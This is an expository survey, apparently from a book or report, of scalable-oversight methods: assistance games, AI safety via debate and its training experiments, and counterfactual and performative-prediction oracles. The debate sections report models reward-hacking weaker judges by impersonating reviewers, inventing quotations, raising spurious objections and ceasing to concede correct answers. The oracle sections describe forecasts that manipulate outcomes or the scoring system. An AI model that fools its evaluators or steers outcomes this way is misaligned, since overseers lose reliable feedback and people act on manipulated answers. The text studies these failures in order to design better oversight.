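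A second test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operated tools such as email or a smart lock on ambiguous instructions. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learned the roles of agent and human, so the overseer was also a model in training. The researchers specified in advance which states were risky and how much harm could follow. On average over ten training runs, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones. The result shows that two systems can learn to coordinate around a known danger, but the test leaves out the harder part of CIRL because the reward covers only the dangers its designers thought to list.

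### Assistance games at scale

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in small worlds with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for a Minecraft-based building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human player knows which house to build, and the assistant has to work it out while helping. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 for each mistake.

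A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to build were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. In Laidlaw and colleagues' method, a neural network predicts the human's next actions and the rewards of possible moves, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to plan the assistant's actions. The researchers tested each assistant over 1,000 games with a simulated human and houses it had not seen in training.

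| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Human building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also reduced the number of actions that real people needed, and participants rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It learned from corrections without being specially trained to. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the player removed one block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. As in the off-switch game, it treated the player's action as evidence about the goal.

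Laidlaw and colleagues hope to apply the method to language models in place of RLHF. In the building game, the simulator contains the player's goal, so it can reward the assistant for achieving it. It also supplies a realistic range of houses, and the researchers could record people building in order to model them. A developer training a general assistant has no record of what users truly want, and would need to supply both the range of possible preferences and the model of human behaviour that Carey's objection concerns. The method's success in the game shows that large assistance games are solvable. But the assistant had no off switch to disable and little to gain by misleading the player, so the game does not test how a capable assistant would treat a person it believed to be wrong.

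## Debate

In the novel-writing example, a helper that gained from the author's success had a reason to overlook faults. Debate removes this common interest by making two AI systems compete, so that one can win only if the other loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* for questions whose answers people cannot check directly.

Two agents are given a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Each agent trains to maximise its probability of winning, usually against a copy of itself. After training, an agent can answer questions without a debate.

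Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge might prefer Bali because it is warmer, until the first agent points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This goes on until one agent has no argument left that would change the judge's mind.

The agents follow one line of argument rather than listing everything that matters to the choice, and an agent that suddenly switches to Hawaii loses. The full case for an answer may be an enormous tree of arguments and counterarguments. But if both agents are strong, each picks its best reply at every turn, so the single path they take is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can learn from a game between two champions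 by counting the score at the end.

### What a debater has reason to influence

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* represents debate as a game with two decision-makers. Each statement has information links from the question and from earlier statements. Arrows run from every statement to the judgement J, and from J to each debater's reward. Anything that raises one debater's reward lowers the other's.

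Let A¹ be a statement by the first debater, A² the second debater's reply, and R¹ the first debater's reward. The first debater can affect its reward along two paths:

A¹ → J → R¹

A¹ → A² → J → R¹

The direct path permits an instrumental control incentive on the judgement, as any evaluation used to train an agent must. The longer path permits one on the opponent's reply. A debater can gain from an argument that its opponent can say little against, whether the argument is sound or its faults are hard to find.

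If the question is how to keep the climate healthy for the next century, and people carry out the winning plan, the judgement affects the climate. But no arrow leads from the climate back to either reward, because the debaters are rewarded when the debate ends. They therefore have no instrumental control incentive on the climate, or on anything else that results from the judgement being carried out. For instance, a debater would not gain by slipping extra computers for itself into the plan unless this made the plan more convincing. The drawback of rewarding debaters so early is that if the judge cannot tell a plan that would fail from one that would work, a debater receives the same reward for either.

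This result assumes that each debate is a separate game. To save people's time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. The human verdicts then become feedback data, as in reward modelling. If debaters kept training while the model learned, an argument that changed the judges' standards in one debate could help a debater win later ones.

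The diagram does not yet represent whether an answer is true. We can add a chance node for this, but the judge cannot observe it directly, so truth can affect the judgement only through what the judge can check and what the opponent can expose. Irving and colleagues therefore rest their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They regard this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

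### How much it pays to be right

Some invented acceptance rates show why this claim matters. A proposer answers a question and earns 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. In two of the three cases below, a critic speaks before the judge decides.

| Case | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 80% | 70% | 10 |
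| Sound critic | 75% | 30% | 45 |
| Critic that fools the judge | 35% | 30% | 5 |

The proposer's incentive to be right is the difference between the rates at which the judge accepts true and false answers. If the proposer learns to solve harder problems and raises its share of true answers from 50% to 90%, its average reward rises by 0.4 times that difference. The increase is 4 points without a critic, 18 with a sound critic and 2 with a critic that fools the judge. A trick of presentation that raised the acceptance of every answer by 10 points would increase the reward more than the gain in accuracy if there were no critic or the critic fooled the judge, but less if the critic were sound.

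The two critics treat true answers differently, but they let through the same share of false ones, so a developer who counted only those would think the critics equally good. If a critic gets a reward of 1 whenever the judge rejects the answer, and half the answers are true, the sound critic averages 0.475 and the one that fools the judge averages 0.675. Training therefore pushes the critic towards fooling the judge whenever the judge can be fooled.

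The original debate game gave debaters less reason to mislead the judge than many later experiments do. Irving and colleagues point out that neither agent has to lie, because both may argue for the same answer and compete to support it best. Those later experiments reward a critic when the judge rejects the proposer's answer, so when the answer is right, the critic can win only by misleading the judge.

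A debater's lie can also be hard to refute if the judge already believes it, because the opponent's argument may rely on premises that the judge doesn't accept. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges and taking a majority vote, training people to judge better, or identifying and excluding the questions that people judge badly.

### What a limited judge can decide in theory

The main theoretical argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. The argument models the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer questions in the class P. If an agent supplies a solution to check, the judge can decide questions in NP. With a proposal and one reply, it can decide questions of the form ∃x∀y.φ(x,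 y), the formula that Leike and colleagues used for the first level of recursive reward modelling.

Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". Irving and colleagues prove that optimal play in a debate can settle any question in PSPACE if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding the best move in a game of limited length.

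Counting prime numbers shows how a long calculation can become a short debate. Suppose a debater claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. It must also give the count for each half of the range, and if the two counts add up to 26, at least one of them is wrong. The opponent names a wrong half, and the debater must split that half in the same way. After at most seven splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For numbers up to a billion, 30 splits are enough, and the judge still does only some addition and one check.

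The opponent has a much harder job, because it must know at every step which half is wrong. The theorem therefore assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and that the original framework covers only deterministic systems. They designed protocols in which an honest debater can always succeed with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. Their protocols also cover systems that behave randomly.

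Irving and colleagues ran one small test. They trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was 59.4% accurate when the pixels were random. Then two programs that could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With the classifier as judge, accuracy rose to 88.9%. It was 74.4% when the dishonest program did not have to name its digit in advance, because that program could then change its claim during the game. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel showed. Irving and colleagues say that debate needs some evidence of this kind, since two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge will never see the coin.

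### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even with reliable evidence, a false conclusion may rest on an argument so long that neither debater can locate the mistake, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a proposer gives an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false. The critic knows from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is false. If the judge has time to check only one step and the critic has to guess which, they find the mistake 1% of the time. The judge then accepts true arguments 100% of the time and false ones 99% of the time, so the proposer has almost no incentive to be right.

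A critic could honestly say that a long argument contains a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about any long argument. Irving and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with debaters that admit ignorance. They want the judge to reward an agent for showing that a question is too hard to settle, but debate is useless if agents can always win by arguing this.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different game in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A prover breaks its case into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

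In the example, the estimator can give every step a probability of 0.99. If the steps are independent, the whole argument then has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover would gain very little by showing that a true step deserves a probability of 1 instead of 0.99. It also cannot point to a large error in the estimates, because it cannot locate the step where its own argument fails.

However, an honest prover's correct conclusion would also get a probability of only 37% if it depended on 100 true steps. The guarantee therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims cause only small changes in the probability of the conclusion. A chain of 100 steps that must all be true is unstable, while an average of 100 separate measurements is stable because lowering each by 0.01 lowers the average by only 0.01. When a stable argument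 exists, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, but the guarantee doesn't cover true conclusions that have only unstable arguments.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play this game on long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

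### Whether training finds the honest strategy

A proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't show that training will find it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate to stop an AI that does research from sabotaging its company's work. The system must have become good at debate, and being good at debate must imply that it is mostly honest. It must also stay honest once in use, and some errors in its work must be tolerable. The diagram and the complexity results mainly concern the link between winning and honesty. The argument that the system has become good at debate depends on guarantees that training has tried enough of the possible strategies.

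*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies the learning process. In its model, a new question arrives in each round. The proposer predicts a yes-or-no answer, the two debaters exchange arguments, and they learn the judge's verdict but never the true answer. They don't know beforehand how the judge decides, only that the judge belongs to a known class. Lechner and colleagues count how often the proposer's prediction is wrong.

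They think this describes the situation better than the complexity results do. Even a very capable AI system is unlikely to solve arbitrary cases of problems that are intractable for ordinary computers. Its advantage over people probably comes from facts and patterns it has learned about the world, so they argue that a theory of oversight should explain how it learns.

Lechner and colleagues show that in some cases opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters can learn them after a constant number of mistakes. An opponent that gains when the proposer loses has no reason to choose arguments that would help the proposer learn from the verdicts how the judge decides. Cooperating debaters can choose the most informative arguments, including the strongest objections. But two cooperating systems might both be rewarded for the same error, which is the danger debate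 was meant to remove. Lechner and colleagues avoid this by defining the common goal as making fewer mistakes about the truth, but a developer cannot reward that directly when the truth is unknown.

In the same model, a judge's errors can cause a much larger number of mistakes by the learner. For any constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least some fixed multiple of d × k if the judge errs in k rounds. With d = 10 and 20 faulty verdicts, the number of mistakes is on the order of 200. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, 20 false labels cause about 20 mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly. So if a judge errs in 1% of debates, the proposer may keep being wrong far more than 1% of the time. These are worst cases, and Lechner and colleagues do not claim that every judge's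 errors spread this way.

### Training against a weaker judge

Early experiments, with mixed results, mostly used reading-comprehension questions about a text that the debaters could see and the judge could not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain in a judge's accuracy from training the debaters.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate gives the proposer a better incentive to answer correctly. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human rater. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller, frozen model that could solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The trained model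 started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

One trained model played both roles, with different prompts. As proposer, it wrote a solution. As critic, it read the solution and wrote a short critique. In each role, it could reason privately before writing. The judge then made eight independent judgments of whether the final answer was correct. Apart from penalties for breaking format and length rules, the proposer's reward was r, the fraction of judgments in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − r. If six of the eight favored the proposer, for example, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not in this training.

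One comparison run trained the model with the same judge but no critic. Another rewarded the model for correct answers, which gives a rough upper limit.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and verified answers. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that training with a critic kept the proposer's accuracy near its peak for many more steps. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising after the peak while its accuracy fell. A developer who lacks the correct answers can't see when accuracy begins to fall, so doesn't know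 when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. For the invented acceptance rates above, with half the answers true, the coefficient is 0.12 without a critic, 0.45 with the sound critic and 0.05 with the critic that fools the judge. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily during training without a critic, but debate kept it stable for much longer.

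Without an opponent, the proposer learned to fool the judge by inserting comments in which it impersonated the judge or a critic, as though someone had already reviewed the work. These comments appeared in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all cases by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other habits.

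Impersonation works on any problem, whereas each kind of mathematical problem needs its own skills. This may explain what happened when the researchers trained models on only a fifth of the problems. A model trained on verified answers did much better on those problems than on new ones, but the gap was smaller for models trained with the judge. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the ability to persuade or fool a judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical ability does.

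Two other methods meant to make the judge harder to fool both did worse than the judge alone. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps.

### What the critic learned

The critic's usual prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions and object only to faults that changed the answer. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right. By late training it rarely did, because conceding usually meant losing. Critics prompted to argue against the solution ended up behaving the same way. The reward had overridden the instruction, as the critic's control incentive on the judgement would suggest.

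Many of the critic's objections were still useful, because it learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. It also learned to quibble over the wording of a problem, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. The critic was therefore not honest in every debate, but the judge resisted most of its bad arguments.

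In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. A limit of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this. At 150 words, the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction of this kind, hacking the judge is probably the default result of training by debate. A word limit also restricts honest criticism, because it prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

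The researchers also trained the critic on solutions from a frozen proposer, with rewards based on the correct answers, to see how well it could do under a better incentive. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for the critic to learn from.

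Another test used a weaker version of the judge that could not reason before deciding and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable and the proposer more accurate. Accuracy with the weaker judge and a reply was nearly the same as with the normal judge and no reply. The replies were full of capital letters and accusations, so the improvement did not come from a more honest debate. Adding a reply made no difference with the normal judge.

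The researchers also told the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it did, and once wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training then brought its accuracy back to about the normal peak, with or without a critic, though debate again kept the judge more reliable. With the weaker judge, they also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing errors until the end of training and made the judge less reliable, but the proposer became about as accurate as in the ordinary runs. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt is easier to train away than a learned disposition.

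In all these runs, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. An answer can be right even if the critic exposes a bad step, so the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. In the theoretical version of debate, the judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, so the experiment may have made judging harder than necessary.

### Why similar experiments came out differently

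Debate can also help without training the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a stronger model, the proposer, solved programming or visual logic problems, and a weaker model judged the solutions. A critic was free to agree with the solution, and no reward depended on the critic's success. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, compared with letting the proposer argue alone. It also shows how often the judge had checked the solution for itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

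| Debater and judge | Change in F1 (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had written instead of testing it. The change was not statistically significant in either pair. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. Five pairs are also too few to separate the effect of these two conditions from that of a general difference in ability.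 *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later update, added mathematics problems and describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability for the judge.

In the three successful pairs, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This resembles the sound critic in the invented example. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further exchanges rarely changed a verdict. But these critics were not rewarded for winning. Kenton and colleagues' critic also conceded at first when it saw no fault, but it learned during training to stop conceding.

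In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that needed less compute. For each question, a model acted as both proposer and critic, writing 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker model acted as judge, scoring every combination. The researchers could then calculate the effect of always choosing, say, the best-scoring of ten solutions and the most damaging of ten critiques. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge scored highest made the proposer less accurate when there was no critic, but more accurate when there was one. Choosing the most damaging critiques did not measurably increase accuracy further.

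This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that, in preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside the proposer was no better than no critic, but the two methods put different kinds of pressure on the proposer. Choosing among ten solutions limits the proposer to what it would already write, whereas many steps of reinforcement learning can teach it a trick, such as impersonation, that hardly ever appeared at the start. A fixed critic may be unable to expose that trick. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge that their method may miss tricks that work across many questions. They also used few questions, and their estimates are too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

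The least encouraging comparison is with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss. Wells and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse as training went on.

In both experiments the critic gained when the judge rejected a solution, so that incentive alone cannot explain the difference. The word limit is one likely cause, since Kenton and colleagues' critic came to dominate the game without it. Another, they suggest, is that the model Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems and judge the solutions well. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

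Easier problems also give an honest critic fewer errors to find. A critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 5% of debates if 95% of solutions are correct, compared with 30% if 70% are correct. In the first case, almost all further reward has to come from false objections. A critic that can do only a little reasoning will also miss some of the real errors. No experiment has varied the word limit, the difficulty of the problems and the amount of reasoning allowed separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

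The proposer can improve even while the critic is fooling the judge. Reinforcement learning of this kind usually compares several attempts at the same problem, so a critic that lowers the reward of every attempt equally leaves their ranking unchanged. In the invented example, the judge still accepts true answers 5 points more often than false ones, which is enough for training to favour true answers. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern when they told the critic to mislead their weaker judge. A rise in the proposer's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the critic is honest or the judge reliable. With a margin of only 5 points, the proposer might also soon find a trick that gets more reward than answering correctly.

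## Prediction systems, counterfactual oracles and iterated amplification

A debater gains by affecting what its judge believes. Developers can avoid this incentive by scoring a system's answers against facts that the answers cannot change, which is how supervised learning usually works. The system answers a question, such as what a photograph shows. Training then adjusts the system so that its answers move closer to a label, the correct answer from an independent source.

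*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* represents supervised learning with a diagram in which the answer and the state of the world both have arrows to the reward, but no arrow leads from the answer to the state. An image classifier would score better if it could choose what each photograph showed, so the state has value of control. But its answer cannot alter the photograph, so the classifier has no instrumental control incentive on the state. The same is true of a system that proves theorems if a program checks the proofs.

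### When a forecast affects the event

A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts when people read it and act on it. Suppose a well-known forecasting system predicts whether a bank will fail within a week, and depositors act on the forecast. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Announcement | Bank fails | Announcement is correct |
|---|---|---|
| "The bank will fail" | 95% | 95% |
| "The bank will survive" | 10% | 90% |
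| None | 15% | – |

A system rewarded for accuracy announces that the bank will fail, because that announcement is right 95% of the time, while an announcement of survival is right 90% of the time. Announcing failure instead of survival raises the bank's chance of failing from 10% to 95%. The system now has an instrumental control incentive on the bank's fate, because the announcement affects the reward through that fate. If the system still announced failure but the bank's fate were what it would have been after an announcement of survival, the system would be right only 10% of the time.

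Rewarding accuracy can also suppress useful warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. Suppose a dam has a 60% chance of bursting if nobody expects it to, and a 5% chance if engineers receive a warning. A warning would be correct 5% of the time and a reassurance 40% of the time, so a system rewarded for accuracy would give the reassurance.

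Restricting what the system can say does not solve this. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider a "low-bandwidth" oracle, an AI system that can act only by answering questions and must choose its answers from a short list. The list is meant to exclude any message that could persuade people to release the system from its confinement. But the bank forecaster can cause a bank run with only two possible answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend low-bandwidth oracles for questions whose best answer stays the same when people hear it.

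### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, gives the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* represents it with a twin network, a graph containing two copies of the world. The copies share the same background facts, such as the bank's finances, but people read the answer only in the actual copy. Let A be the answer, S the actual state and S̃ the state in the copy where nobody reads it. The arrows are

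A → S,  A → R,  S̃ → R.

The answer still affects the actual world, but the reward now depends on the counterfactual world instead of the actual one, and the answer can't influence the counterfactual world. No path therefore leads from the answer through either state to the reward.

Nobody can observe a counterfactual world directly, so Armstrong and O'Rourke create real cases in which the answer goes unread. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides what happens:

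- Usually, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and is switched off, and people then read the answer.
- Occasionally, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the event, compares it with the answer and pays the reward.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) draws one diagram for when people read the counterfactual oracle's answer and another for when they don't. The reward is constant when people read the answer, so no arrow enters the reward node in that diagram. In the other diagram, no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore never has both an incentive to change the world and a way to do so.

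If erasures happen 1% of the time, announcing that the bank will fail earns an average of 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015, and announcing that it will survive earns 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.0085. So the oracle announces survival, and the bank then survives 90% of the time. For the dam, a warning is correct in 60% of unread cases, so the oracle gives one and the engineers can act on it.

The automatic system can get a number instead of a yes or no by using a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score to a forecaster that reports its true expectation. If F is the quantity to be predicted and o is the oracle's answer, one proper rule is −(F − o)². Let I be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward I × −(F − o)² is highest on average when o is the expected value of F given an erasure, because the oracle's answer can't affect F in those cases. In the bank example, that answer is 15%.

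Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. A self-confirming prediction for that company would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions went unread, but not when people read them.

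The procedure has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erasures, so at an erasure rate of 1% it needs about 10,000 questions to get 100 labels. When an answer is erased, someone must still do whatever is needed to check it. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for example, doctors must try the treatment even though nobody has read the oracle's answer. The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* puts the erasures only in the model the agent plans with, so users never lose an answer, but the agent must then correctly predict what would happen if nobody read its answers.

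Users must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle may anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. A commenter on the forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* imagines several groups each running their own oracle for the stock market. When one group's answer goes unread, the others' answers still move prices, so the oracles could learn from one another to make manipulative predictions.

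### Whether the scoring system can be manipulated

During an erasure, the oracle's answer still reaches the scoring system that computes its reward. If the answer can exploit a flaw in that system, it can change the reward by manipulating the system. Armstrong and O'Rourke state that their result holds only if the oracle can't do this.

When the twin-network diagram was discussed on an online forum, a reader objected that the proposal assumed, without explanation, that the scoring system was safe from manipulation and measured the right quantity. The researchers who drew the diagram agreed that their argument was valid only under these assumptions.

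*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes a defence in which developers keep the answer in protected storage until the label exists, then use a simple program to measure the distance between the two. This leaves much less open to manipulation than showing the answer to a human rater. A commenter replied that the program is still a physical system, so the defence depends on containing an oracle that may be looking for ways around it. The twin network removes the incentive to change the event but cannot be used to determine how secure the scoring system is.

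The post also lists the danger that the oracle might predict that a hostile government or AI system will one day control its training signal, and give answers that benefit that controller. In the diagram, this adds an arrow from the answer to whoever sets the reward, even when no present user reads the answer.

### Rewarding forecasts that people do read

A counterfactual oracle describes what would happen if nobody read its answer, and that assumption becomes false when a user reads the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the answer then describes the wrong world. Some researchers instead look for ways to reward forecasts that stay accurate after they are published.

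Ordinary proper scoring rules do not guarantee this. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on them assumes the forecast does not affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the forecast can affect the event, the report with the highest expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes.

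A second invented bank has a 0.2 + 0.5p chance of failure after a published forecast of p, and a 0.3 chance if there is no forecast. The only accurate forecast is 40%, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Under the rule −(F − p)², where F is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, the expected penalty for a forecast of p is 0.2 + 0.1p. This is 0.24 for an honest forecast of 40% and 0.2 for a forecast of 0. The forecaster therefore announces 0, even though the true chance of failure will then be 20%.

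The direction of the error can depend on details of the scoring rule that would normally be irrelevant. Adding F² to the score gives the rule 2pF − p². If the forecast has no effect on F, the best forecast stays the same. Here the forecast does affect F, so the expected score becomes 0.4p, and the forecaster maximizes it by predicting certain failure (p = 1).

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some scoring rules bring the best forecast as close as we like to one that comes true, provided the forecast's influence is bounded. We can construct such a rule for the second bank from Armstrong and O'Rourke's general formula for proper rules, g(p) + (F − p)g′(p), where g is any strictly convex, differentiable function. If g(p) = e⁵⁰ᵖ, the best forecast is 42%, and the bank then fails 41% of the time.

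| How the forecaster is rewarded | Forecast | Chance of failure after publication |
|---|---|---|
| −(F − p)² | 0% | 20% |
| 2pF − p² | 100% | 70% |
| The rule with g(p) = e⁵⁰ᵖ | 42% | 41% |
| −(F − p)², only when nobody reads the forecast | 30% | 35% |

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule can achieve this for predictions with more than two outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but the model also includes audits and covers only two outcomes.

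Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the user might take, and score only the one for the action the user chooses. The user's response to the forecast then no longer makes it wrong. But the forecaster may still gain by influencing the choice. Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of failing if a regulator lends to it, and will almost certainly fail if the regulator refuses. A forecaster that falsely predicts the bank will fail even with the loan may persuade the regulator to refuse, and its forecast for refusal will then be almost perfectly accurate.

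*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters. If each receives its own score minus its rival's, and both make the same forecast, neither gains when the event becomes easier to predict. Debate is also zero-sum, but the forecasters' scores depend on the outcome instead of a judge's opinion.

### Choosing among forecasts that would all come true

An oracle that always gives self-consistent answers, ones that remain correct after people read them, may still have several to choose from. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Answers of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced. The question gives the oracle no basis for choosing among them, but its choice will affect the company. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises the same concern, and adds that a system maximising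 its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

Heitzig proposes removing the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities according to a fixed rule. Readers may act on any part of the set. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from their actions, and the oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition.

For the second bank, suppose readers respond to the highest probability in the reported set. The calculation begins with 30%, the chance of failure if the oracle reports nothing. Reporting 30% would raise the chance to 35%, reporting 35% would raise it to 37.5%, and so on towards 40%. If the oracle reports intervals, its answer is 30% to 40%. Because the smallest set may leave out some self-consistent forecasts, Heitzig also defines a version that includes them all.

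This specifies what an oracle should report, but not how to train one to report it. The oracle needs an estimate of how people would react to every possible answer, and Heitzig notes that proper scoring rules are hard to design for forecasts that are sets.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, focus on training the predictor to predict the effects of its own published answers without rewarding it for causing those effects. Training uses a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after an answer is published may affect the updates or the choice of later predictors. This second condition rules out the kind of selection across training rounds that led Krueger and colleagues' learners to exploit their own earlier behaviour.

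The dataset also has to distinguish facts from people's statements. It would record a company's claim that its product is safe as something the company said, and the predictor would estimate whether the claim is true. Otherwise, a predictor might learn to repeat what people say, including what they say to get their way.

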